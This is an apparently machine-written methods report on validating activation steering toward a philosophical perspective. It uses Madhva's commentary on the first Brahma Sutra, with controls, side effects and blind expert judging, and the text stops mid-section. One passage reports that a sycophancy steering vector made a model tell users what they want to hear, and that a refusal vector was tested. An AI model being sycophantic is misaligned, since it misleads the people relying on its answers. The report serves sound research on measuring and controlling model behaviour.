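# Testing whether a steered language model takes the intended perspective: blind experts, word and citation counts, and reference commentaries

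## Steering, perspectives and what the test has to show

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Before it picks each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Steering means changing those activations while the model writes, to push its text toward a chosen property. The property may be a mood, a topic such as weddings, or a perspective. A perspective is a connected set of claims, reasons and ways of reading that a school, a thinker or a group brings to a question.

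Perspectives are harder to check than topics. Anyone can see whether a paragraph is about weddings. Judging whether a paragraph reads a scripture as a thirteenth-century theologian did takes more than recognising his vocabulary, because a text can be full of his favourite words and still defend a doctrine he rejected.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) steered three small open models as they wrote statements on nine issues, including immigration and gun control. They had the statements rated on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The ratings correlated with the steering, at about 0.61 in the most responsive model and 0.38 in the least. Such ratings measure a text's political slant, but not whether it gives the reasons a conservative would give or only uses conservative phrases.

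### How steering works

The usual recipe starts from two contrasting sets of texts, say a few hundred passages written from the perspective and a few hundred written from other perspectives. The model reads every passage while the researcher records its activations at one layer. The researcher averages the activations over each set and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation over the target texts) − (mean activation over the contrast texts)

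The result, v, is the steering vector. When the model later writes something new, the researcher adds it in at the same layer:

h ← h + αv

In this update, h is the model's activation at the chosen layer for the token it is processing, v is the steering vector (a list of numbers of the same length as h), and α is the steering strength, a number that multiplies v. The arrow means that the sum replaces the old value of h, so all later layers compute from the new value. When α is zero, the model writes as it would without steering. A negative α steers it in the opposite direction, and a very large α of either sign degrades the text. Kim and colleagues found that their models produced incoherent or thin text when α was above 30 or below −30. Those limits don't carry over to other set-ups, because Kim and colleagues also scaled the vector by the spread of the activations.

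Researchers get v in other ways too. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) gets it from just one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", by taking the difference between the activations they produce. Its wedding vector got an older model, GPT-2-XL, to write about weddings more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without steering. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts lawmakers' ideology from activations, and used its coefficients as v. These methods all add v in much the same way.

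Prompting changes the model's input, and fine-tuning trains the model further to change its weights, the stored numbers it learned in training. Steering leaves both unchanged, so it takes up no room in the prompt. The experimenter can also adjust its strength gradually, but needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell answers over the internet do not normally give.

For testing, a more important difference is that a prompt such as "comment on this verse as Madhva would" states the request in words, while a steering vector is a list of numbers labelled only by the texts it came from. Testers have to examine the output to find out what the vector pushes toward. What it can push toward is also limited. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* expresses doubt that the technique can teach a model a new skill, and its experiments did not examine effects on reasoning.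 If a model never learned a theologian's arguments, adding a vector will probably not supply them, though it may well supply his tone.

### One aphorism and three commentators

The Brahma Sutras are a collection of terse aphorisms, or sutras, on the teaching of the Upanishads, the philosophical portions of the Vedas. The founders of the rival schools of Vedanta each wrote a commentary on the sutras. The first sutra, 1.1.1, is *athato brahma-jijnasa*, roughly "then, therefore, the enquiry into Brahman", where Brahman is ultimate reality.

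A model could be steered to comment on this aphorism as Madhva would. Madhva founded Dvaita, the dualist school, in the thirteenth century. His is the target perspective, the one that steering should produce. The rival perspectives, which a reader could confuse with his, are those of two other great commentators, Shankara of Advaita (non-dualism) and Ramanuja of Vishishtadvaita (qualified non-dualism).

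The aphorism makes a good test because it leaves much unstated, and the commentators fill the gaps differently. "Then" means after something that the aphorism does not specify, and "therefore" refers to a reason that is not stated. Shankara's and Ramanuja's answers below come from George Thibaut's English translations, in Shankara, *Vedânta-Sûtras with Sankara Bhâshya*, and Ramanuja, *Vedanta Sutras*. Madhva's come from a standard history, Dasgupta (1949), *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 4*.

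| Commentator | "Then": after what? | "Therefore": for what reason? | What is Brahman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankara | After the student has four spiritual qualifications; prior study of ritual duty is optional | The fruits of ritual perish, while knowledge of Brahman attains the highest aim | The Self of everyone |
| Ramanuja | After the study of ritual works | The fruit of works is limited and passes away; the fruit of knowing Brahman is endless | The highest Person, free from all imperfection, with countless good qualities |
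| Madhva, in Dasgupta | After the student has become fit, in one of three grades | The grace of the Lord Vishnu | Vishnu, who has every quality in full and so cannot be the imperfect soul |

Each row has an argument behind it. Shankara's four qualifications are telling the eternal from the non-eternal, giving up desire for the fruits of one's actions, acquiring tranquillity, self-restraint and the related disciplines, and wanting release. He refuses to make ritual study a precondition for the enquiry into Brahman because ritual duty concerns acts still to be done and brings passing happiness, while Brahman already exists and knowing it brings eternal bliss.

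Ramanuja treats the enquiry into ritual and the enquiry into Brahman as halves of one body of doctrine. An objector in his commentary asks why someone who has learned the Veda, and already knows that ritual works bring only temporary results, should need a systematic study of ritual. Ramanuja answers that by the same reasoning nobody would need a systematic study of Brahman either, since the Veda's text by itself already covers Brahman.

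Madhva's account of grace depends on his claim that the soul's bondage to the world is real. Knowledge can dispel an illusion, but it cannot by itself end real bondage, so release has to come from Vishnu. Vishnu is pleased when a soul knows him as the perfect being, from whom souls differ, and he then frees it. Dasgupta draws part of this reasoning from later members of the school, notably Jaya-tirtha, but the reading of "therefore" is Madhva's own. A footnote in Dasgupta's *History of Indian Philosophy* quotes his Sanskrit, which gives the grace of Vishnu as the sense of the word and calls Vishnu the mover of all mental states. Sarma, in *Vyasatirtha and the Question of Eligibility*, similarly argues that the school's seemingly procedural sixteenth-century dispute with Advaita over who may begin the enquiry reflects disagreement about what exists, how people know it and how they reach release.

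The commentators also share a great deal. Shankara and Ramanuja both take "then" as immediate sequence and make Brahman the grammatical object of the enquiry. They also quote the same line of the Chandogya Upanishad on merit that perishes and the same line of the Taittiriya on the knower of Brahman. Shankara, Ramanuja and Madhva all connect the word "Brahman" with greatness. For Shankara this greatness implies eternal purity, intelligence and freedom, for Ramanuja it belongs in full only to the Lord, and for Madhva it proves that the Lord is not the soul. Self-control, one of Shankara's requirements, is also part of Madhva's middle grade of fitness.

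Of the two rival views, Ramanuja's is closer to the target, Madhva's. The headings of Râmânuja (1904), *The Vedântâ-Sûtras*, indicate that Ramanuja goes on under this same aphorism to argue that difference and plurality are real, a position he shares with Madhva against Shankara. A steered comment that praises a personal Lord and insists that the world is real has therefore moved away from Shankara's view but not yet reached Madhva's.

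### The Darshana Graph corpus

*Darshana Graph* (Bose, 2026) provides texts for experiments of this kind in a convenient form. It contains 125,040 records of Hindu, Buddhist and Jain texts in translation. About 92% are from the Pali Canon of early Buddhism, which has no part in the Vedanta dispute. The useful records are the about 8,500 that align the work of eighteen commentators verse by verse, so that a single record for an aphorism can hold Shankara's, Ramanuja's and Madhva's comments side by side.

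Bose prints a sample for 1.1.1, with one excerpt per commentator. The excerpts need checking because, as Bose notes, they are paraphrases. Compared with Thibaut's English, the Shankara excerpt is accurate but incomplete. It correctly places the enquiry after certain "means", but omits what those means are, that ritual study is optional, and that Brahman is identical with the Self. The Ramanuja excerpt has the right order and reason, but attaches the reason to "then", while Ramanuja attaches it to "therefore".

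Madhva's excerpt is the problematic one. It agrees with Dasgupta in calling Brahman the Supreme Lord, distinct from all individual souls. It then says that the student begins after seeing that ritual alone cannot secure release. Dasgupta's account contains something close to that (ritual observance earns only an inferior grace), but the excerpt omits grace, the name of Vishnu and the three grades of fitness, which leaves a reason that is nearly Ramanuja's. An experimenter who compared texts with this excerpt would credit a text with Madhva's perspective for arguing like Ramanuja, his rival. The corpus stores the full commentaries, and a test should use those.

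Thibaut translated both Shankara and Ramanuja, while S. Subba Rau translated Madhva. A steering vector contrasting Madhva with his rivals in these translations would therefore capture differences between the translators as well as between the theologians. Bose did not try to separate the two and lists this as a limitation. The file with Thibaut's two translations also had a scraping fault that left its 1,043 records with only six distinct identifiers, so removing duplicates by identifier would have deleted over 99% of them. Bose found and repaired the fault, but it raised no error message, so experimenters would do well to count the records.

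### What a text can pick up without the perspective

A steered text may acquire the topic of the target perspective, its vocabulary, its manner of arguing, and its claims together with the reasons for them. These can come apart. "This aphorism asks what a student needs before studying Brahman" has the topic and nothing else; any of the three commentators could have written it. "Vishnu, grace, devotion and release are the themes with which the enquiry opens" adds vocabulary that leans toward Madhva, yet asserts almost nothing. Now consider an invented comment with more in it:

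> The enquiry into Brahman begins in devotion to Vishnu. Some opponents hold that the soul needs no grace. This view is untenable, for scripture declares that the knower of Brahman attains the highest. When the Lord's grace removes ignorance, the soul sees that it was never other than Brahman.

The comment is on the right topic and uses Madhva's words. It also follows much of his manner, naming an opponent, rejecting him and citing scripture. Somebody skimming for devotional language would take it for Dvaita, but a Dvaita scholar would reject it because its last sentence states Shankara's doctrine.

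The reverse can happen as well:

> People really are trapped, and learning the truth is not enough to open the door. God opens it for those whose understanding of him pleases him, and they are still not God after they leave.

This has no Sanskrit, no opponent and no citation, and it gives Madhva's reason for the enquiry.

Bose found the same gap with real commentaries. When he used a language model to extract relations between concepts from each passage, the schools disagreed most about how the self relates to Brahman. He also used embeddings, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar content lie close together. When he compared the schools' average embeddings, they differed least on Brahman. Bose attributes this to commentators using nearly the same vocabulary to assert opposite things about a concept. He calls the embedding work preliminary, and nobody has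 formally measured how accurate the extracted relations are. But for the self and Brahman, the extraction agrees with the long-standing scholarly account of what Vedantins argue about, so the embeddings are more likely to be misleading here.

There is some reason to expect steering to fall into this gap. As a rough picture, suppose that the steering vector is a sum of parts:

v ≈ v(topic) + v(vocabulary) + v(manner) + v(claims) + v(everything else)

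If both sets of texts comment on the same aphorisms, the subtraction mostly cancels the topic and leaves whatever differs consistently between the sets. A favourite word that recurs in passage after passage survives the averaging well, while a particular argument about why bondage must be real may occur in only a handful of passages and fade. The strength α multiplies the whole sum, so turning it up to get more of Madhva's claims also brings more of his vocabulary and more of Subba Rau's wording. Real activations need not divide so neatly, and a model may well represent a school's doctrine as a separate direction, but an experimenter cannot assume this because doctrine and wording can be mixed in the same vector.

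### What would count as success

Psychologists faced this problem when they had to determine whether a questionnaire meant to measure anxiety did so, since anxiety has no agreed standard measure. In a 1955 paper, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. Because there is no perfect measure to compare the score with, researchers have to check whether it varies as the property should.

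In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske distinguished two kinds of evidence that a test is valid. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same property agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not correlate strongly with measures of other properties that people could confuse with the intended one. They proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table for examining both at once. The political experiment found convergence when Kim and colleagues trained regressions on scores derived from lawmakers' votes, then applied them to models imitating news outlets. The predictions correlated at between 0.72 and 0.80 with human analysts' slant ratings of the outlets. For Madhva, convergence would mean that a scholar's verdict and an independent comparison with Madhva's commentary pick out the same steered texts. Discrimination would mean that a "Madhva score"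 does not rise just as fast for Ramanuja, or for devout English prose in general.

An experimenter can check a comment against Madhva's commentary to see whether it reads aphorism 1.1.1 as he did, even if scripture has no single correct reading. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computational Hermeneutics* that several valid interpretations of a work can coexist, and that tests which assume a single right answer suit cultural tasks badly. That is a good reason not to ask whether the model has understood the aphorism correctly. A steered model might also produce an argument that Madhva never wrote but that follows from what he held, and his followers produced many such arguments over the centuries. An experimenter should therefore decide before seeing any output whether the target is Madhva's own reading or that of his school.

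The claim under test then has two halves. Steered texts should express the target perspective more than control texts do, a control text being one that the model produced without the intended steering. They should also express the target more than they express the rivals. If M, S and R stand for a text's scores for Madhva, Shankara and Ramanuja, then on average:

M(steered) > M(control)

M(steered) > S(steered) and M(steered) > R(steered)

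Neither condition is enough alone. A vector that makes the model more pious in general could raise the Madhva score above the controls but raise the Ramanuja score even more. A model that already wrote like Madhva before steering would meet the second condition even if the vector did nothing. The second condition also assumes that the three scores are on the same scale, which they won't be if, for instance, the list of Madhva words is twice as long as the list for Shankara. The obvious precaution is to score the human commentaries first, because a measure that cannot distinguish Madhva's own writing from Ramanuja's is of little use for judging a model's.

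Three measures can supply the scores. In blind attribution, a judge assigns a text to one of the perspectives without knowing how it was produced or what the experimenter intended. Lexical and citation metrics count the words, set phrases and citations in a text and record which authorities it cites. The steered text can also be compared with reference commentaries, which human writers of known perspective wrote on the same passage.

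## Control conditions: what else a steering vector can change

If a steered comment on aphorism 1.1.1 scores 0.7 for Madhva, that score does not by itself show that steering produced Madhva's perspective. The model may write like that without steering, the vector may have made it more devout in general, or the measure may give 0.7 to any English prose about Vishnu. Control conditions are sets of comparison texts on the same passages, used to rule out these explanations one at a time.

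| Control condition | How to get it | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered text | Same model, prompt and aphorism, with α at zero | The model writes this way anyway |
| Random vector | A random direction rescaled to the length of v, at the same α | Any push of that size changes the text this way |
| Rival vector | The same recipe, with Ramanuja as the target | The vector carries only what Vedanta commentators share |
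| Plain prompt | No vector, but the instruction "comment as Madhva would" | The model cannot write from this perspective at all |
| Human text | The commentaries of Madhva and his rivals | The measure cannot tell the perspectives apart |

The plain prompt and the human commentaries test the experimental setup more than the vector. If the measure separates the human commentaries but not the prompted texts, the model probably doesn't know Madhva's reading well enough to write it, and a vector is unlikely to help. But human text is a poor guide to how large a steering effect should be, because a translated medieval commentary differs from a model's paragraph in many ways unrelated to doctrine.

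### Random and orthogonal vectors

Adding any long vector to the activations disturbs the model in a way that can favour one perspective. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, steered three open models toward Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, or toward utilitarian ethics, which judges it by the welfare it produces. In all three models, a random vector of the same length lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Anyone who compared a "Kantian" vector only with unsteered text would have seen a relative shift toward Kant and wrongly attributed it to the vector's Kantian content.

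The random vector has to be as long as v because the size of the push is α times the vector's length. Several random vectors are needed, since a single one can have an odd effect by chance; Xu and Sun used ten in their main experiment. They don't need to be made orthogonal (at right angles) to v, because a random vector is almost always close to orthogonal already. The cosine between two vectors runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (same direction), and for random vectors of 4,096 numbers it is typically within about 0.016 of zero.

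A much-quoted result about orthogonal vectors concerns something else. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, asked whether a steering vector is the only one that produces its effect. For a small push, the change in the model's scores for the next token is approximately

change ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that records how sensitive each score is to each activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv. Adding v₀ changes the vector and leaves the output as it was, and because models have many such ineffective directions, infinitely many vectors should do the same job.

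To test this, they built vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two models. They compared v with v plus a random orthogonal vector on 100 unseen prompts, using automatic classifiers to score the trait. The difference averaged 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other, both below their 0.2 cutoff for a negligible difference. According to another version of the abstract, titled *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, the perturbed vectors were 95–100% as effective as the original.

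Every perturbed vector still contained v, so the experiment does not show that a random vector works as well as v. It may not show much about perturbation either. The added vector had length one, while v, by Venkatesh and Kurapath's formula, was a raw difference of averages. Xu and Sun's raw differences were roughly 6 to 18 units long. If v was similar in length, the perturbation turned it by only 3 to 10 degrees. Even so, when Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 orthogonal directions per trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

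Two vectors can also seem equivalent because neither changed the output much. In one case, two sentiment vectors extracted by different methods had a cosine of −0.54, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet their outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Calling both vectors successful would also require comparing their outputs with unsteered text.

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a 2024 forum post, provides better evidence that quite different vectors can have similar effects. The vectors came from an algorithm that looks for orthogonal vectors with similar effects, so they don't show that a random vector would also work. For the Madhva experiment, this suggests that a successful vector need not be the model's only internal representation of Madhva's thought. The experimenter still has to run a random vector in place of v.

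### The vector for a rival

A random vector cannot show whether v is specific to Madhva, because it contains nothing of Vedanta. A vector built for Ramanuja by the same recipe can. Xu and Sun call this comparison the competing-target test. With M and R again as the Madhva and Ramanuja scores, and v_M and v_R as the two vectors:

specificity = ½ × [ (M under v_M − M under v_R) + (R under v_R − R under v_M) ]

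Averaging the two brackets corrects for vectors of unequal strength. Suppose both vectors only make the text more devout, but v_M does so more strongly, so that v_M gives 0.6 on both scores and v_R gives 0.4. The first bracket is then +0.2, which looks like success for Madhva, but the second is −0.2, so specificity is correctly zero.

Xu and Sun's Kantian and utilitarian vectors barely separated the two frameworks. They built each vector by contrasting a model's activations under an instruction to apply the framework with its activations under a neutral instruction, then tested the vectors on eight unseen moral dilemmas. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for both frameworks, giving credit for the reasoning but not for naming the framework. Prompting for a framework raised its score and lowered the other's, separating them by 0.75 to 1 point. The vectors instead moved both scores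 together, and their effects differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. Xu and Sun had decided in advance that the smallest useful difference was 1/12 of a point. Every setting they tested fell below that threshold, as did the main setting when they tested it on 24 further dilemmas.

Some of the evidence does not depend on a judge's scores. At the higher strength, between a twentieth and a third of the answers were word for word the same under the Kantian and the utilitarian vector. In two of the three models, nearly all of these differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. This evidence matters because the scores are less reliable. No human rated the answers, and a second model judge agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian score, although it led to the same conclusion.

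The explanation lies in how the two vectors overlap. Any pair can be written as a shared part s and a specific part d:

v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

Here d accounted for only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled the vector for an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. So the vectors mostly encoded a general instruction to reason like a moral philosopher, with little information about which philosopher.

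The results were different for tone vectors built in the same way. The optimistic and pessimistic vectors each moved the text toward the intended tone, and at twice their natural length they passed the test in every model. This suggests a risk in steering toward Madhva, because his devotional manner may be easier to steer than his doctrine.

An experimenter can reduce the shared part by contrasting Madhva with his rivals, as in the earlier recipe, instead of with neutral text. Xu and Sun tried the equivalent with two ethical frameworks. At its natural length, the direction separating the frameworks recovered about a tenth of the separation that prompting achieved, no more than a random vector did. At higher strengths, it recovered between a quarter and four tenths before quality fell too far, against at most an eighth for a random vector, so the effect was real but much weaker than that of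 a plain prompt.

### Remapping the answers

A vector can also pass all these comparisons because it encodes the format of the test. Much steering research scores models on multiple-choice questions, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check whether a vector encodes the meaning of an answer or its label.

The main dataset, NormBank, classifies behaviour in context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The vectors were built with the options always labelled A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. A vector pushing from taboo to expected should therefore make the model favour C over A, but this could be because C means "expected" or because the vector promotes the letter C itself. To test this, the vector was frozen and the options were relabelled, for instance with A for expected,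 B for taboo and C for normal. The model should now favour A over B if the vector encodes meaning, but still favour C over A if it encodes the label.

With the original labels, steering raised the margin between the target and source answers by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale more than random vectors of equal length did. A rise of 3 on this scale multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 20. Under the five other labellings, the effect measured by the old labels stayed between 3.00 and 4.13. The effect measured by the answers' meaning ranged from 2.18 down to −0.97, so with some labellings the vector pushed the model away from the judgment it was built to produce.

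The letters might still have been a proxy for positions on the page. Gao and colleagues therefore also replaced A, B, C with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3 and shuffled the order of the rows, making 108 versions of each test. They treated A, X and 1 as having the same place in their sequences, which they call the index. The table gives the average effects by model, along with the difference between index and meaning on a second dataset, MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

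| Model | NormBank: meaning | NormBank: index | NormBank: row | MNLI: index minus meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 | −1.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 | 2.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 | 3.09 |

Three of the models followed the index more than the meaning on both datasets, while Qwen did the opposite on both. The overall pattern reversed on a third dataset, Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions bad, ok or good. Averaged over the models, meaning had more effect than the index under all five relabellings. The reason is unclear, because Gao and colleagues also used a different layer and strength for this dataset, and less closely matched pairs of actions. The artefact is common, but a new experiment may or may not have it.

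They also traced the source of the index effect by taking the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any options. The index effect then fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. The meaning effect was also below 0.01, so removing this artefact did not reveal successful steering by meaning.

Testing a vector on free text avoids answer labels and can reverse the result of a multiple-choice test. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for refusing requests and for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The refusal vector did well on multiple choice but had no clear effect on free answers. The sycophancy vector failed on multiple choice but raised sycophancy in free answers by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale. Model judges scored the free answers, and their scores agreed closely with those of blinded humans.

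A test of perspective should therefore use written comments, but comments have their own incidental features. Madhva's translator may open paragraphs in a characteristic way, or his commentary may quote opponents in a fixed form. The experimenter can borrow the method by keeping the vector fixed and changing the format, for example by asking for a letter to a student or plain English without Sanskrit terms. If the Madhva score falls sharply when the format changes, the vector probably encoded the format.

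### Several strengths and unseen passages

Testing at a single strength can mislead if that strength is too weak or too strong. Weak steering may leave the text unchanged. In one of Xu and Sun's models, most of the answers that matched under the two vectors also matched the unsteered answer. Strong steering degrades the prose, which can raise the target score by removing rival vocabulary or repeating a word that counts towards it. The target score should rise over a range of positive strengths while the text stays coherent, and ideally fall when the strength, α, is negative. Each strength also needs its own controls, because the effects of random and rival vectors grow with α too.

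The choice of passages matters just as much. A vector built partly from comments on aphorism 1.1.1 may contain phrases from those comments, so a good result on 1.1.1 could come partly from those phrases. Xu and Sun had three steering settings that passed the usual reliability checks, including beating random vectors, on the four dilemmas they used for development, but none passed on the eight unseen dilemmas.

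Averages over passages also hide how much the effect of steering varies. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors built from seven types of prompt and found that all seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended. Results also differ between models. Many of the models tested in *Steering off Course* (2025) showed no improvement from steering, and some got worse. An experimenter should report how many aphorisms moved toward Madhva as well as the mean, and should not assume that a result from one model holds for another.

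The sample size for a claim about new passages is the number of aphorisms, not the number of comments. Fifty comments on one aphorism are strong evidence only about that aphorism. With eight passages, an exact test that flips the sign of each passage's result has only 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, so its p-value cannot be below 1/256, however large the effect. For Madhva, the unseen passages should include aphorisms on which he and Ramanuja disagree, because even a perfect vector would produce no separation on the others.

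### Side effects on the prose

Even a vector that pushes toward the target will usually change other things. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, measured these changes in three open models and eleven datasets of opposed behaviours, such as seeking or disavowing wealth. A model judge compared steered and unsteered answers and proposed 1,028 differences. A human merged these into 26 features, and the researchers kept the 15 on which the judge agreed well enough with one human annotator. These include formality, ambiguity, depth of reasoning and whether claims have supporting evidence.

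Adarsh and colleagues ran 495 tests, one for each combination of model, dataset and feature, and 424 showed a statistically significant change. Steered text was more ambiguous in 94% of the tests for ambiguity, more contradictory in 91% of those for contradiction and richer in metaphor in 76% of those for metaphor. Other features changed less consistently. Support by evidence fell in 49% of its tests and rose in 33%, and reasoning became deeper in one model and shallower in the other two. The usual check for damage is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. Its correlation with each feature was no higher than 0.38, so a check based on perplexity would have missed most of these changes. Adarsh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which steering added repetition and invented facts to summaries.

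The comparison was with unsteered text, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from these particular vectors and how much would have come from adding any vector. Either way, such changes can distort a test of perspective. If steering toward Madhva happens to make the model cite more, a citation count will rise even if the doctrine hasn't changed. If steering makes the prose contradictory, a scholar may reject a comment even though its main argument is Madhva's.

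Adarsh and colleagues tried to repair the damage by adding a second vector for the affected feature:

h ← h + αv ± βw

Here w is the vector for a feature such as formality, and β is its strength. On the six features the researchers tried, this returned the score to its unsteered level in 78% of cases, and the model's preferred answer to the original question stayed the same in about 93%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers applied it only to texts where a feature had swung from one extreme to the other, and they raised β step by step until a text succeeded. Of the 484 successful repairs that a human read, 74% were clean and 16% had noticeable repetition. The idea is still useful as a control, because an experimenter who suspects that formality explains the Madhva score can steer with the formality vector alone and see whether the score rises.

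### Side effects that ought to happen

Some spill-over is a good sign, because a vector that captures Madhva's thought should also move the model toward the claims he shares with Ramanuja, such as the reality of plurality, and away from Shankara's claims. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used this kind of prediction in *Steering Geometry* to test whether vectors for human values encode the values or only shortcuts to the right answers.

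They took the predictions from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. With twenty values, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, and the predicted similarity of two values k steps apart is the cosine of k × 18°, which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The researchers used several methods to build a vector for each value, subtracted the average of all twenty to remove what they shared, and correlated the similarities between the resulting vectors with the predictions.

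Methods that compare activations over contrasting texts, like the one used in this report, matched the theory moderately well. On an untuned model, the mean-difference method reached a correlation of 0.46 and the best method 0.51. Methods that optimise a vector until the model gives the desired answers had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.12, although they were about as accurate on the value they targeted. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the mean-difference method's correlation fell to 0.24.

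Low geometric agreement alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that an optimised vector can contain components that have no effect on the output, which would lower its similarity to other vectors without changing the model's behaviour. The behavioural results are stronger evidence. When Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward one value and tested the other nineteen, the contrast-based methods tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, while the optimised methods showed almost no such pattern. The test used two-option questions, so it is worth repeating on free text.

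In the Vedanta experiment, a rise in the Ramanuja score is ambiguous until the experimenter separates the claims Ramanuja shares with Madhva from those on which they differ. If steering works as intended, the shared claims should become more common. On disputed points, such as whether grace or the perishable fruit of ritual explains the word "therefore", Madhva's answer should become more common relative to Ramanuja's.

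### If the text is right, does the cause matter?

An editor could rightly object that these controls are unnecessary for a fixed set of comments that a competent reader has checked in full. A comment that gives Madhva's reading with Madhva's reasons is good, whichever direction in the activations produced it. If a Dvaita scholar has read and approved thirty comments, they are no worse for their readers even if many other vectors, or even a random one, could have produced them.

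However, the objection confuses the direction inside the model that produced the text with the feature of the text that earned the score. An editor who cares only about the output can ignore the direction, but the feature is part of the output. A comment that scored well because it repeats "Vishnu" is a bad comment, and the editor has good reason to want to know that.

How a vector produces its effect inside the model starts to matter once someone relies on texts that nobody has checked. Gao and colleagues' vectors gave excellent results while the labels stayed the same, but pushed some judgments the wrong way when only the labels changed. A vector that conveys Madhva's view correctly by reproducing his translator's phrasing could fail in the same way on an aphorism that calls for different phrasing, or when a user asks for a short summary. Someone who uses the vector on similar passages,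 with the same model, prompt format and strength as in the test, runs a smaller risk than someone who expects it to work in general.

A researcher who says that the model has a "Madhva direction", or who uses v to detect Dvaita ideas in other texts, also needs evidence that v does not respond equally to Ramanuja. A developer who offers users a choice of perspectives needs the same evidence. If the vectors for two schools produce the same comment, as Xu and Sun's often did for two ethical theories, the user has no choice, even if each comment looks plausible on its own.

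## Blind attribution by human experts

The most direct test of whether a comment takes Madhva's perspective is blind attribution by people who have studied him. But experts have biases, and what their score means depends on the question they answered.

### Two older tests of imitation

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test" on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to enter a chat room with five liberals with doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among five libertarians, and Caplan was willing to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would. A voter guessing at random would identify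 the impostor one time in six.

The judges in this design belong to the group that the impostor imitates. One reader of Caplan's post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals more easily than conservatives. By the same reasoning, a test of steering toward Madhva needs judges who belong to the Dvaita tradition or have studied it closely, and general knowledge of Indian philosophy may not be enough.

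The judges must also not know who wrote each text. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, another libertarian, tried to simulate liberal arguments in public, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. As he pointed out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), they already knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans were already using a similar test, the imitation game, which they adapted from the parlour game behind Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. *Groups and Individuals* (Evans, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic version, in which a judge questions two hidden players. One belongs to the judge's social group and answers naturally, while the other comes from a different group and pretends to belong. The judge then decides which is which.

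Collins and Evans designed the game to detect what they call interactional expertise, fluency in a group's language without the ability to do what its members do. According to Physics World's *spot the physicist*, Collins had spent so long among gravitational-wave physicists that he could essentially pass as one of them. In another experiment, described in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision by talking to them about colour. A lifetime among people who talk about colour seems to be enough to make colour-blind people fluent in that language.

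These results are mildly encouraging for steering, because a language model has been exposed to a great deal of language and nothing else. They also show that a successful imitation proves little about the imitator, since a colour-blind person who passes still cannot see the colours. This limit matters less for a written comment on a sutra, because a text can state all the claims and reasons that make up Madhva's reading.

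### Which school is this, or which text is genuine?

Experimenters can ask experts whether a text belongs to the school of Madhva, Ramanuja or Shankara, and steering succeeds if the experts are right. They can also ask experts to pick out the text Madhva really wrote from a set of imitations, in which case steering succeeds if the experts are wrong. An accuracy of 90% would therefore be an excellent result on the first test but a poor one on the second.

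The two scores can also differ for the same set of texts. An expert may recognise every steered comment as Dvaita but also identify every one as machine-written from its phrasing. That would still be a success for anyone who wants a model to explain Madhva's position. Conversely, a vague comment about devotion might pass as genuine without stating anything that distinguishes Madhva's position from Ramanuja's. In Caplan's test and the imitation game, judges decide who is genuine, so the results do not show whether they could confuse the target with a third group.

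Asking experts which school a text belongs to is a better test of whether a vector produces a particular perspective than asking whether the text is genuine. The second question is useful when the aim is to reproduce an author's manner as well as his views, or to learn whether readers could mistake the output for the author's own writing.

### Running the test

The experimenter starts with unseen aphorisms on which the three commentators disagree. With ten aphorisms and three vectors, one for each commentator, the model produces thirty comments. The experimenter should choose which outputs go to the experts by a rule fixed in advance. If the experimenter picks the best of several attempts, the results depend on the experimenter's taste as well as on the vector.

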